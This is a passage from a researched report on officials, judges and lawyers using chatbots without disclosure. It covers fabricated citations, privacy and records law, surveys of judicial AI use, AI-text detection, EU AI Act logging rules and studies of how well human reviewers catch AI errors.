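Two months later South Africa's government made the same kind of mistake in a policy on AI. The cabinet approved a draft national policy, and the communications department published it on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. Journalists then found that some of its academic sources did not exist. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, puts the number at six or more of 67. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April in a statement on X, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of It All* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fake citations* (2026) quotes him as calling the failure "not a mere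 technical issue". The withdrawal delayed the policy but spared the public from commenting on a document based on unreliable evidence.

Anyone can easily check a published reference list without permission, so these cases came to light within weeks. As with arbitration awards, checking the references does not reveal that a chatbot wrote an argument if its sources are real.

### A lawyer's suspicion and an agent's camera

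On the day of a court hearing in the Australian state of Victoria, a government lawyer noticed odd wording in a child protection worker's report. The worker had written it to help the Children's Court decide whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker's manager had signed the report, and the court had received it about a week before the hearing.

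The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes the worst error. The worker's report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later counted the doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. Language models tend to produce what is usual, and assessments of parents usually treat toys as a good sign.

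The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and sound more professional, but denied entering personal information. The department could not check this, because its systems recorded only that someone had opened the ChatGPT website. The commissioner's office still found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them the tool. The suspect passages were also full of names, and someone in a hurry was unlikely to have removed them all before using ChatGPT and put them back afterwards. The department withdrew the report and filed another. The errors had not changed any decision about the child.

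It then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. The figure is an estimate, because reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from a chatbot or from the unit's generally poor work. One of the samples describes a filthy family home with empty pizza boxes, "overflowing trash cans" and "a musty odor". The American vocabulary makes it likely that a chatbot wrote the passage. More seriously, a chatbot asked to expand a note about an untidy house could have added the pizza boxes, and a later reader of the file would have no way to tell whether any worker saw them.

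The department's logs showed that nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. It emailed them in April 2024 to ask for examples of safe and constructive use. Ten replied. The email also reminded employees of the rules, which may explain why so few responded.

On 20 November 2025 the federal judge Sara Ellis issued a 233-page opinion explaining why she had restricted immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists in Chicago. Ellis's *Opinion and Order* (2025) finds the government's evidence not credible, largely because footage from the agents' body cameras contradicted their written reports. One agent had written that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed them simply standing at least 30 feet away when agents first fired pepper balls and tear gas.

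In a footnote, Ellis described a recording in which an agent asked ChatGPT to compile the narrative for a force report from a brief sentence and several images, according to Fortune (2025). She wrote that this "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", as quoted in ABC7 Chicago's *Federal judge's report shares details on use of force*. Her caution is justified, because agents can write inaccurate reports without help, and Gizmodo's *Judge Says ICE Used ChatGPT to Write Use of Force Reports* notes that the footage concerns at least one report. But a force report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why the agent acted, and any details ChatGPT added beyond the sentence and images would have been guesswork.

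The point was never tested at trial. An appeals court had already temporarily blocked Ellis's order, and in January 2026 she let the plaintiffs drop the case, according to Law360's *Chicago Headline Club et al v. Noem et al*.

### When a prompt is a public record

Records laws generally do not need to mention chatbots to cover them. Washington's Public Records Act applies to any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or keeps, in any form. A prompt about a city's tenant protection plans fits that definition just as an email does. The law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt therefore warns the state's ports in *Navigating the Digital Tide* that using AI does not relieve them of their legal duties.

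Whether a conversation counts as a public record depends on its subject, even if the official used a private account. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers information that another person holds on a public body's behalf. The technology department applied this to Kyle's official chats, but his private questions were not disclosed. In *Nissen v. Pierce County* (2015), Washington State's Supreme Court similarly held that a prosecutor's work-related texts on a private phone could be public records.

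When an official uses a personal account, however, that official may be the only person who can produce the record. Several of the Washington logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT, "How do I export my ChatGPT history?" An employee who leaves out an embarrassing conversation is unlikely to be caught, since the employer has at most a browsing log to compare with the export. *Nissen*, which lets employees search their own phones, partly addresses this by requiring them to describe the search under oath.

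A request under either law can't recover a conversation that nobody saved. The request to Bellingham and Everett produced no chats by elected officials, though Lund told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for emails, proclamations and speeches. She had not been logged in, so the program had not kept her history. Washington requires officials to retain most records, but Lund considered her chats "transitory" records, which agencies may discard once they no longer need them. That may be right for a reworded email but is more doubtful for a proclamation, and nobody can judge without the chats. Lund now makes sure that she is logged in.

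British law makes it a crime to destroy information after someone has requested it, if the aim is to prevent its release. This deters officials from deleting their chat history after a request, but not from using a setting that never saves it.

Contractors' use of chatbots leaves another gap in what the public can see. Deloitte ran its chatbot, MyAssist, on its own private cloud. The public can read the firm's letters about it because two departments received them, but the departments did not hold the prompts.

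### Confidential information typed into a chatbot

The Victorian commissioner's office treats typing personal information into the free version of ChatGPT as disclosing it to OpenAI, even if nobody there reads it. OpenAI can then decide how to use the information, for example to train later models. The office goes too far in saying that OpenAI owns the information, because the company's terms leave ownership with the user, though this is little help to a department that cannot see what its employee typed.

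Removing names is often not enough, because the remaining details can still identify a family. The office also counts the chatbot's answer as newly collected personal information, which the department must take reasonable steps to keep accurate. On that view, the passage about the doll breached privacy law even if the worker typed in no names.

There is no evidence that the child's details reached a stranger, and a model is unlikely to repeat a passage that appeared only once in its training text. The harm so far is the loss of control over those details and the distress of the parents and the carer, who spoke of anxiety when they learned of the disclosure. But stored conversations can leak or end up in a lawsuit, and a family's history, unlike a password, can't be changed afterward.

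The Washington cities blacked out parts of their logs before releasing them to reporters, including details of an active police investigation and sensitive code for tracking homeless encampments. Employees had already given this information to OpenAI, and in Everett all but four of those using ChatGPT had the free version.

Many governments are therefore moving staff to chatbots under contract. Everett now tells employees to use Microsoft Copilot unless they obtain an exemption, and the European Commission has built its own tool, GPT@EC. In August 2025 OpenAI offered US federal agencies a year of the business version of ChatGPT for $1. Such contracts can keep prompts out of training data and let the employer store them, which would also help with records requests. Chatbots under contract can still give false answers, as happened when Deloitte used MyAssist, which kept its prompts confidential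 but got citations wrong.

The Victorian commissioner's office decided that guidance was not enough for child protection. It ordered the department to block 15 tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, until 5 November 2026. Staff also had to stop using the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office software. The list did not include AI features in common search engines. A block on the department's network also cannot stop a worker from using a chatbot on a private phone, where the department would have no browsing log.

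## How common the use is: surveys and their limits

Few employers have browsing records like those of the Victorian child protection department, so researchers usually have to ask judges and lawyers whether they use AI. Because anyone who wants to hide their use can decline to answer, some researchers have looked for signs of AI in documents instead.

### A random sample of US federal judges

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, randomly selected 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active federal judges and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Linna believes it is the first random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

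The way researchers choose their sample can decide the result. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews with 13 state and federal judges, all of whom used generative AI. The interviewers had picked them as early adopters, so this result was guaranteed. Such interviews are better for learning how judges use AI than for estimating how many do. Several of the 13 avoided AI for legal research because checking the answers took as much time as the AI saved, and some used it only in private or incognito modes.

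Of the 112 judges in the random sample who replied, 69 (61.6%) had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Most of the 69 did so only occasionally. Of all respondents, 22.4% used a tool daily or weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely.

The judges preferred legal research products to general chatbots. Of those surveyed, 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI features and 28.6% had used ChatGPT, though nobody used ChatGPT every day. The 61.6% figure is therefore not the share of judges who consult ChatGPT or Perplexity.

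The most common task was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other court documents, and three said they used it to edit them. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", a phrase the questionnaire did not explain.

Some of the answers contradict each other. When the researchers asked about tasks, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or used AI too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of a Westlaw feature as AI. The researchers deliberately left the term undefined, and one judge asked whether text prediction would qualify. The share of respondents who use AI is therefore 49% or 62%, depending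 on the question.

### The 390 judges who did not reply

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which would put the true figure for any use between roughly 53% and 70%. That margin accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the judges who replied resemble the 390 out of 502 who did not.

Without that assumption, the possible range is wide. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used AI, the users would be 69 out of 502, or 14%. If all of them had, the users would be 459 out of 502, or 91%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the replies do not rule them out. If the judges who did not reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who did, the share would be about 38%. Most federal judges have plausibly used AI at work, but the survey does not establish it.

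Nobody knows whether the judges who didn't reply use AI more or less than those who did. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer. But the questionnaire went out less than six weeks after Grassley had published the letters from Neals and Wingate, which may have made judges reluctant to admit using AI. The researchers promised confidentiality, although they also collected email addresses. One judge wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. Four others replied by email only to say that they did not use AI, and the researchers counted them among the 112.

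The survey can't support fine comparisons either. Only six of 51 appeals court judges replied. Weekly or daily use was higher among bankruptcy judges (32%) than district judges (14%), but those percentages represent only ten and six judges.

### What judges know about their own staff

The researchers also asked judges how their staff used AI. About 40% said their staff used it for legal research, and 45% said their staff did not use it at all. These answers are less reliable than the judges' answers about themselves. One judge wrote "I don't know", and another was not certain whether the staff used any AI. If asked in June 2025, Neals would probably have said that nobody in his chambers used ChatGPT, because he had forbidden it.

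Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their clerks' AI use than to believe clerks are using AI when they aren't. That seems right, especially where the judge has banned its use.

A third of the judges permitted AI use in chambers, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, 24.1% had no official policy, and the rest had no staff.

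These labels don't reliably show what a judge allows. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. Another, with no official policy, does not let staff use AI to draft court documents or analyse the law. A new clerk who moved between those two chambers could easily misunderstand what was allowed. Training would help, but only 39% of judges recalled the court administration offering any.

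The researchers measured use but did not ask whether judges told the parties, or whether clerks told the judge, so the undisclosed share is unknown.

### UNESCO, Colombia and Brazil

The most widely repeated figure for the world's courts is much older. It comes from a survey that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, began in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that 44% of the "judicial operators" surveyed were already using AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

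Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) report in *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* that UNESCO sent the questionnaire to its own network and that 563 people in 96 countries answered, an average of about six per country. Respondents included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers as well as judges. Half of the users had tried AI only once or used it about once a month, so roughly 22% of respondents used it more often than that. People who belong to a UNESCO network and answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than the average judge.

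Others have dropped these qualifications when repeating the figure. In a June 2026 press release, the UN's development agency wrote that 44% "already use AI tools in their work" (UNDP, 2026), without mentioning that the data were more than two years old. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) gives the date but describes the 44% as "actively using ChatGPT", a stronger claim than UNESCO made. The survey is still useful as a record of late 2023 and early 2024, but it cannot show how many judges use AI now.

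Larger surveys of a single court system come from Colombia. Gutiérrez, who had criticised Padilla's ruling on Twitter, helped run two of them among court staff taking a 50-hour course on AI. At the start of the course, in early 2024, 26% of 1,391 respondents said they had used generative AI for work. At the end, 44% of 824 said so. The course probably encouraged some staff to try it, but over 500 fewer people answered the second survey, and the researchers could not match the two sets of answers. Part of the increase may therefore come from less interested students dropping out.

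The judiciary sent its own survey to all court staff in July 2024. Of the 3,152 who answered, 920 (29%) had used an AI tool that made their work easier or faster. The respondents chose to take part and made up about 8% of the workforce. According to the Higher Council of the Judiciary, nearly 92% of them wanted guidelines, which they received that December.

In the course surveys, more than 80% of users had free versions of AI tools, which the December rules told staff to avoid. Only 4% of chatbot users at the start of the course said they used the answers without checking or correcting them. The true share is probably higher, because few people would admit to this, especially on a course about responsible use. Some respondents were also unsure what AI is. Five named SAMAI, a platform for viewing and filing court documents that is not an AI tool.

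Brazil's National Council of Justice surveyed its courts in May and June 2024, and about 9% of magistrates and 6% of staff replied. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that 15% of the magistrates and 11% of the staff mentioned using generative AI to search for case law, the use most likely to produce an invented citation. 70% of magistrates thought such tools could help with these searches.

### Lawyers, and the problem of asking about concealed use

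Estimates of how many lawyers use AI vary widely. Zhang and Xu (2025) collected several in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*. One survey found that 79% of lawyers used language-model tools, while another found that 80% of lawyers in Florida did not. In a survey of more than 1,200 professionals in several countries, 26% actively used generative AI. Differences in dates, samples and wording explain much of the variation. Some of the data also come from companies that sell legal software, such as Clio and Thomson Reuters, which have a commercial interest in making AI use look normal.

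Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. Ten had not used AI professionally. They gave cost, confidentiality, poor results and office rules as the main obstacles. One said her office had told its lawyers to avoid AI outside the two big legal databases. The sample is too small to estimate how common such use is.

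Zhang and Xu also cite a finding that 15% of law firms had warned staff against unauthorised use. The warnings suggest that employers are worried about such use, but they don't measure how often it happens. Surveys that ask directly about secret use may undercount it, because people may be unwilling to admit to a stranger what they have not told their boss.

Survey researchers have a partial remedy. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" shows that a person has used AI secretly, but researchers can still estimate how many people have. If 60 people in 100 answer "yes", about 50 did so because the coin landed heads. The other ten came from the 50 or so who had to answer truthfully, so about 20% have used AI secretly. The coin adds a lot of noise, so the method needs large samples, and an estimate from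 only 112 judges would be very rough.

### Looking for AI in the text

Detection software does not depend on people admitting that they used a chatbot. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a study that applies such software to government documents, lists the main approaches. Some programs measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since chatbots favour likely words. Developers train others, such as Pangram, on matched samples of human and machine writing. A third method estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection without judging any single document. Researchers who applied it to peer reviews written for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release estimated the share at between 6.5% and 16.9%.

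All these methods sometimes flag human writing (a false positive) and sometimes miss machine writing. Running them on old documents is a simple way to test for false positives. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so anything they flag in a text from 2019 is almost certainly a mistake.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, from US federal courts. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The share flagged then rose every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The sample seems to contain about 200 complaints per year, so the 2026 figure represents about 36 flagged complaints and could easily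 be off by five points in either direction, but the rise since 2023 is far too large to be chance.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes the method. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal texts, and other researchers have found that detectors wrongly flag writing by people working in a second language. Detectors also miss a lot of AI text. In one study, paraphrasing the text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

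Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which largely answers the objection about legal texts. People writing in a second language presumably filed some of those complaints too. The objection about paraphrasing is sound, but it implies that the real share is above 18%. Georgetown Law has better reason to doubt that AI caused the growth in lawsuits by people without lawyers. That growth began in 2021 and may owe much to household debt. Even if AI wrote a complaint, the plaintiff might have sued without it.

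Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, reached a similar result with a different method. He scored complaints by self-represented people on three features of style that earlier research had linked to AI, and set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. He then subtracted the share of old complaints above the threshold from the share of new ones. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for complaints written without a court's standard form between ChatGPT's release and 2025.

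That is higher than Shah and Levy's figures for most of the same period, probably partly because Cohen-Sasson looked only at people without lawyers, in two categories of case where self-representation had grown fast. A looser test could also explain it. He calls his measure a proxy because he had no direct evidence that any of these people used AI. The flagged complaints cited more authorities than the others, which gives a chatbot more chances to invent one. Courts also dismissed them more often, 61.1% against 53.6%.

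The closest evidence on public officials comes from parliaments. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) describes a program that classifies individual paragraphs in British and Swedish parliamentary documents. It rarely flagged texts from before the era of language models but flagged them much more often afterwards, especially in the last year or two. The people who wrote the documents consistently failed to disclose where and how they used AI, despite strong recommendations to do so. The researchers had not yet tested whether the program could still detect AI-generated text after it was reworded.

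None of these three studies examined judges' rulings. Chatbot text would be harder to detect there, because a judge may paste two chatbot sentences into twenty pages of ordinary prose, and detectors do worse on mixed texts. Detectors are also better suited to estimating how common AI use is than to proving that a particular person used it. A few false positives barely change an estimate for 1,600 complaints, but a single one on a ruling could lead to a false accusation against a judge.

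### Sixteen judges in the database

In an updated version of their paper, Cheong and colleagues give an April 2026 count of 1,345 cases in which courts had identified invented citations. Of these, 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges.

Those 16 judges are a worldwide count covering several years. In the survey of US federal judges, 69 of the 112 respondents reported using AI. Even if none of the judges who did not reply had ever used it, the result would imply about 240 users in the US federal courts alone.

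Most of the 69 used legal research tools, though many did so only rarely, and just two said they drafted court documents with AI. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that hundreds of judges have escaped consequences for misuse. The count also doesn't prove that judges are more careful than lawyers, since there are far fewer judges.

AI use, errors and detection can each change without the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges use AI for research in 10,000 rulings a year, and that it puts a false citation into 5% of the drafts, or 500. If the judges and their clerks catch 90% of these, 50 bad rulings go out. If somebody notices one in five of those and a court writes about it, the public record contains ten cases. The next year AI use doubles, but chambers now catch 95% of the bad drafts, so the record again contains ten cases. If chambers had still caught only 90% and the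 parties had stopped looking up citations, the record would have contained fewer cases even though 100 bad rulings had gone out.

Some AI errors never leave the court, so they would not appear in a database of court decisions. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question out of curiosity. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

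The gap between use and detection is easier to estimate for filings. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, US federal courts receive about 38,000 new civil cases a quarter, excluding prisoners' petitions. If Shah and Levy's sample is typical and 18% of the complaints contain AI text, that makes nearly 7,000 a quarter. Charlotin's database, which covers all courts and types of document worldwide, has been growing by about 450 cases a quarter. But many of the 7,000 complaints may be accurate, and many plaintiffs may have broken no rule by using AI.

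Written opinions cover only part of what courts notice. *Visible to the Court* (2026) sorts about 800 US federal opinions that mention AI, of which 217 concern its use in the proceedings themselves, often in a party's filings. Judges may also miss fake cases cited in briefs. One judge in the survey, with 3,500 to 5,500 open cases at any time, expected to miss invented cases and quotations in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out.

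## What unrecorded use does to audit trails and human review

A decision normally faces five checks: the author's own verification, a superior's review, the opponent's challenge, an appeal, and a later inspection by an outsider. The federal judge who expects to miss invented cases unless the opposing lawyer points them out is relying on the opponent's challenge. Each checker needs different information about how a text was produced, so hidden chatbot use weakens some checks much more than others.

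### What each checker has to know

Authors have to know which statements come from sources they have read and which come from a program. They usually do, so secrecy does the least harm at this stage. But someone hiding chatbot use can't ask a colleague to check the doubtful passages. People who don't realise they have used AI, as may have happened to the English litigant who said he had searched Google, may also see nothing to check.

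A judge who has worked with a clerk for a year knows roughly how careful she is, and uses that to decide how closely to read her drafts. That experience misleads the judge if the clerk starts pasting in chatbot text without saying so, because a chatbot can cite ten real cases and invent the eleventh in the same tone. Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written DOGE's explanations, spotted some bad ones but had no particular reason to distrust all of them.

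People can check a filing or decision that affects them only if they know what it relies on. In Mata v. Avianca, the airline's lawyers could look up the cases cited against it without knowing that a chatbot had supplied them. The scholars who lost their grants had no stated basis to check, because their letters mentioned neither the DEI label nor ChatGPT.

An appeals court needs a judge's written reasons, but it can test them without knowing who drafted them. If it also wants to know whether the judge made the decision himself, it has to rely largely on what he chooses to tell it, as the Fifth Circuit did with Wingate.

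Outside auditors need a stored record of chatbot use and a way to find it. An auditor who wants to know whether chatbot summaries put tenants at a disadvantage in eviction cases must first identify the rulings in which the judge used one. If no ruling mentions it, she can't draw a sample. In the Sincelejo case, Colombia's Corte Suprema knew which quotations were false but did not establish whether a chatbot had written them. Hidden use therefore does the most damage to outside audits, the check best suited to revealing a pattern across many decisions.

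### Errors that leave a trace and errors that do not

Nearly all the known cases came to light because of something false in the text. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls these errors of commission: a made-up case, a wrong quotation, a misstated holding. A reader can check them against a source. But nothing in the text reveals errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or a material fact left out. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to save. His example is AI-written filings that ignore rulings binding on the local court, which the New York judge Gerald Lebovits calls "jurisdictional slippage".

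Suppose a tenant raises three defences against eviction in a forty-page brief. The judge asks a chatbot for a summary, which leaves out the third. He considers the other two fairly, rejects both, and cites only real cases, which he describes accurately. A citation checker would find nothing wrong. The tenant might notice that the ruling doesn't address her third defence, but she would probably think the judge had found it too weak to mention.

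A skewed summary is just as hard to spot for anyone who hasn't read the original. The Everett employee could correct ChatGPT's summary of public comments only because he or she had read the comments.

When a chatbot suggests the outcome of a case, the ruling may contain no error for a reviewer to find. A judge could ask a chatbot who should win, come to share its view, and write sound reasons in his own words. Padilla asked ChatGPT a similar question, and the public knows only because he published it.

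Court databases of invented citations are therefore poor evidence of how often these other errors occur. If developers eliminate invented citations, they will also remove the clue that has exposed most hidden use so far, and omissions may not decline as quickly.

### What a record would have to hold

To reconstruct how a chatbot contributed to a decision, an outsider would need:

1. the product, the exact model version, the date, and any features that were on, such as web search;
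2. every prompt, with the documents the user uploaded and the earlier messages in the conversation;
3. the complete answers, including those the user discarded;
4. the drafts between the chatbot's answer and the final text, with the name of whoever made each change;
5. a note of who checked which passage, and against what source.

Each item answers a question that some court could not settle. The discarded answers would show whether the user kept asking until the program gave the answer the user wanted, but Colombia's 2024 rules do not require judges to keep them. The drafts could have shown the appeals judges in Esquel how much of the reasoning was Richeri's own.

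The fifth item is the easiest to reduce to a formality. In *Withers*, according to Williams, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, and a lawyer filed invented citations anyway. A signature under "I have reviewed this document" would have added nothing, whereas somebody can test a specific claim such as "I read *Oakes* on Westlaw, pages 4 to 9".

Courts can keep records of chatbot prompts. Williams reports that New York's state courts retain the prompts of judges and court staff as institutional records, subject to audit and disclosure. This presumably works only for software the courts control, so it would miss a clerk's use of a chatbot on her own phone.

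A serious objection to storing judges' prompts is that they may reveal half-formed thoughts that the secrecy of deliberations exists to protect. A judge who fears publication may also ask worse questions or switch to a private account. But the law already has ways to protect sensitive working papers. In June 2026, a New York court held that a litigant's prompts had conditional protection as trial preparation material. A court could likewise keep its judges' prompts sealed and open them only when a party has specific grounds for suspicion, such as a false quotation. A sealed record would still have been enough to establish what happened in Sincelejo.

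### Why asking again is no substitute

An investigator without the original conversation can retype the prompt, as the staff of Colombia's constitutional court did with Padilla's questions, but the chatbot may give a different answer.

One reason a chatbot can answer the same question differently is that it chooses its words partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always take the most likely word, but even then its answer can change. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites an experiment by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. With the temperature at zero, the models often contradicted themselves when asked the same question again, some of them on up to half the questions. These are older models,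 but many of the rulings now in dispute date from the years when people used them.

Companies also withdraw old versions of their models and change current ones without renaming them. Williams notes that performance is often unstable within a named version. Besides the typed question, the model may work from uploaded files, web pages and earlier conversations.

Rerunning a prompt can still provide good evidence of where a nonexistent case came from, for example if the chatbot produces the same case in thirty runs out of a hundred. But failing to reproduce the case proves very little, so an official who has deleted the conversation cannot rely on rerunning the prompt to confirm what happened or to clear himself.

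### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk list covers AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as well as similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court.

Under the Act as published in 2024, the company that supplies such a system (the provider) must build it to log events automatically and to let a person oversee it. The person or body that uses it professionally (the deployer) must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs for at least six months. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The logging rule is meant for tracing risks and faults, and does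 not expressly require courts to save every prompt and answer.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the list applies to courts:

| Tool | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or reasons for a judge | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case and suggests precedents | High-risk |
| Searches a case-law database by keyword | Not high-risk |
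| Corrects the style of a judgment the judge has written | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Helps a party's lawyer write a brief | Not high-risk |

The last line leaves out the lawyers who file most of the invented citations that come from professionals. But a company cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by promising that a judge will review the output, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with the classification.

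The list covers officials only in certain fields, including essential public benefits, policing and migration. A European official who sorted humanities grants with a chatbot, as Justin Fox did, would probably not be covered. A child protection report might be covered if a court had commissioned it, since the draft treats some court-appointed experts as acting on the court's behalf.

The guidelines are not binding, though ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes them as the main guide to interpretation available so far. The duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses.

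### A judge who simply opens ChatGPT

Whether the high-risk rules apply to a general chatbot depends mainly on how its provider describes it, not on how a judge uses it. If the provider's stated purpose includes no listed high-risk use, the system is not high-risk. But the European Commission says that when a company presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising suggests the opposite. On that reading, a chatbot marketed for every kind of office work could be high-risk even if no judge ever used it.

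If the company clearly rules out judicial work and a judge uses the chatbot for it anyway, the judge may take on the duties of a provider. Under the Act, this can happen when a user changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether entering the facts of a case amounts to such a change, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidance on that provision. If entering case facts did count, the result would be odd, because a judge can hardly write the technical documentation for ChatGPT.

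The practical difficulty is greater than the legal one. Using a private account does not make official work a personal activity, so the Act's exemption for personal use would not help the judge. But if the court has banned chatbots and a clerk uses one secretly, it is debatable whether the court is the deployer. Deployers have to keep only the logs they control, and the court controls none of the logs in a personal account. It also cannot train someone to oversee a tool that it doesn't know about. The Act will probably improve the records for software that courts buy but do little to improve the records of undisclosed chatbot use.

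In a related objection to the oversight rules, Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that the law's guarantee of human scrutiny remains a formality if lawyers and judges defer to fluent text. She offers no experiment of her own, so her argument depends on how people behave when they review a machine's work.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant never responds, so no opponent is there to find mistakes. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that checked each case against seven legal requirements. It answered "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explained why, and highlighted the passages in the case file it relied on.

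Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were then randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. On one requirement, tracing the amount of the debt through the documents, they made 62% fewer errors.

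The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right. On six of the seven requirements, they did slightly better than the assistant alone, so they were evidently not just agreeing with it. That counts against the view that human review of AI is always a fiction.

The student study is weaker evidence about hidden chatbot use, where almost everything that helped the students is missing. They knew they were reading a machine's answers. Each answer was a yes or no with the evidence marked, and they had more than twice the four minutes that the court's own attorneys take on a case. A judge reading a clerk's draft may not know that a chatbot was used, and may have no highlighted passages to check. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations without evidence made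 people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A polished chatbot memo is much closer to those explanations than to the answers the students saw. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

Research on real judges mostly concerns risk scores, which predict, for example, whether a defendant will miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, does not find that judges follow the scores blindly. In one study judges followed a score's recommendation 70% of the time, perhaps only because they often agreed with it. Several others found that people frequently overrode the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it did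 not have. However, a chatbot's draft already includes the reasons that a judge given only a score would still have to write, so there is less to make the judge stop and think.

People may check more once they have seen a chatbot fail. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had come across invented citations said they verified answers more often. The causation could equally run the other way, since students who check more will find more fakes. If seeing errors does make people more careful, secrecy slows the spread of that caution, because a clerk who quietly deletes a fake case doesn't warn anyone else in chambers.

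For most legal tasks, reviewers have little to guide them on where to look. Williams argues that they would need to know how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. He finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular products fail but largely neglect the other two questions. Courts respond by ordering people to review carefully, but cannot tell them how much review is enough.

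### The case for judging only the result

A judge who reads every source, checks every summary against the file and rewrites the reasons until she agrees with them is fully answerable for her ruling, even if software wrote the first draft. On this view, recording the tool distracts from what matters, which is whether the ruling is right. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on using AI to interpret contracts, says it is "not obvious" that AI brings more error or variance to an already imperfect system.

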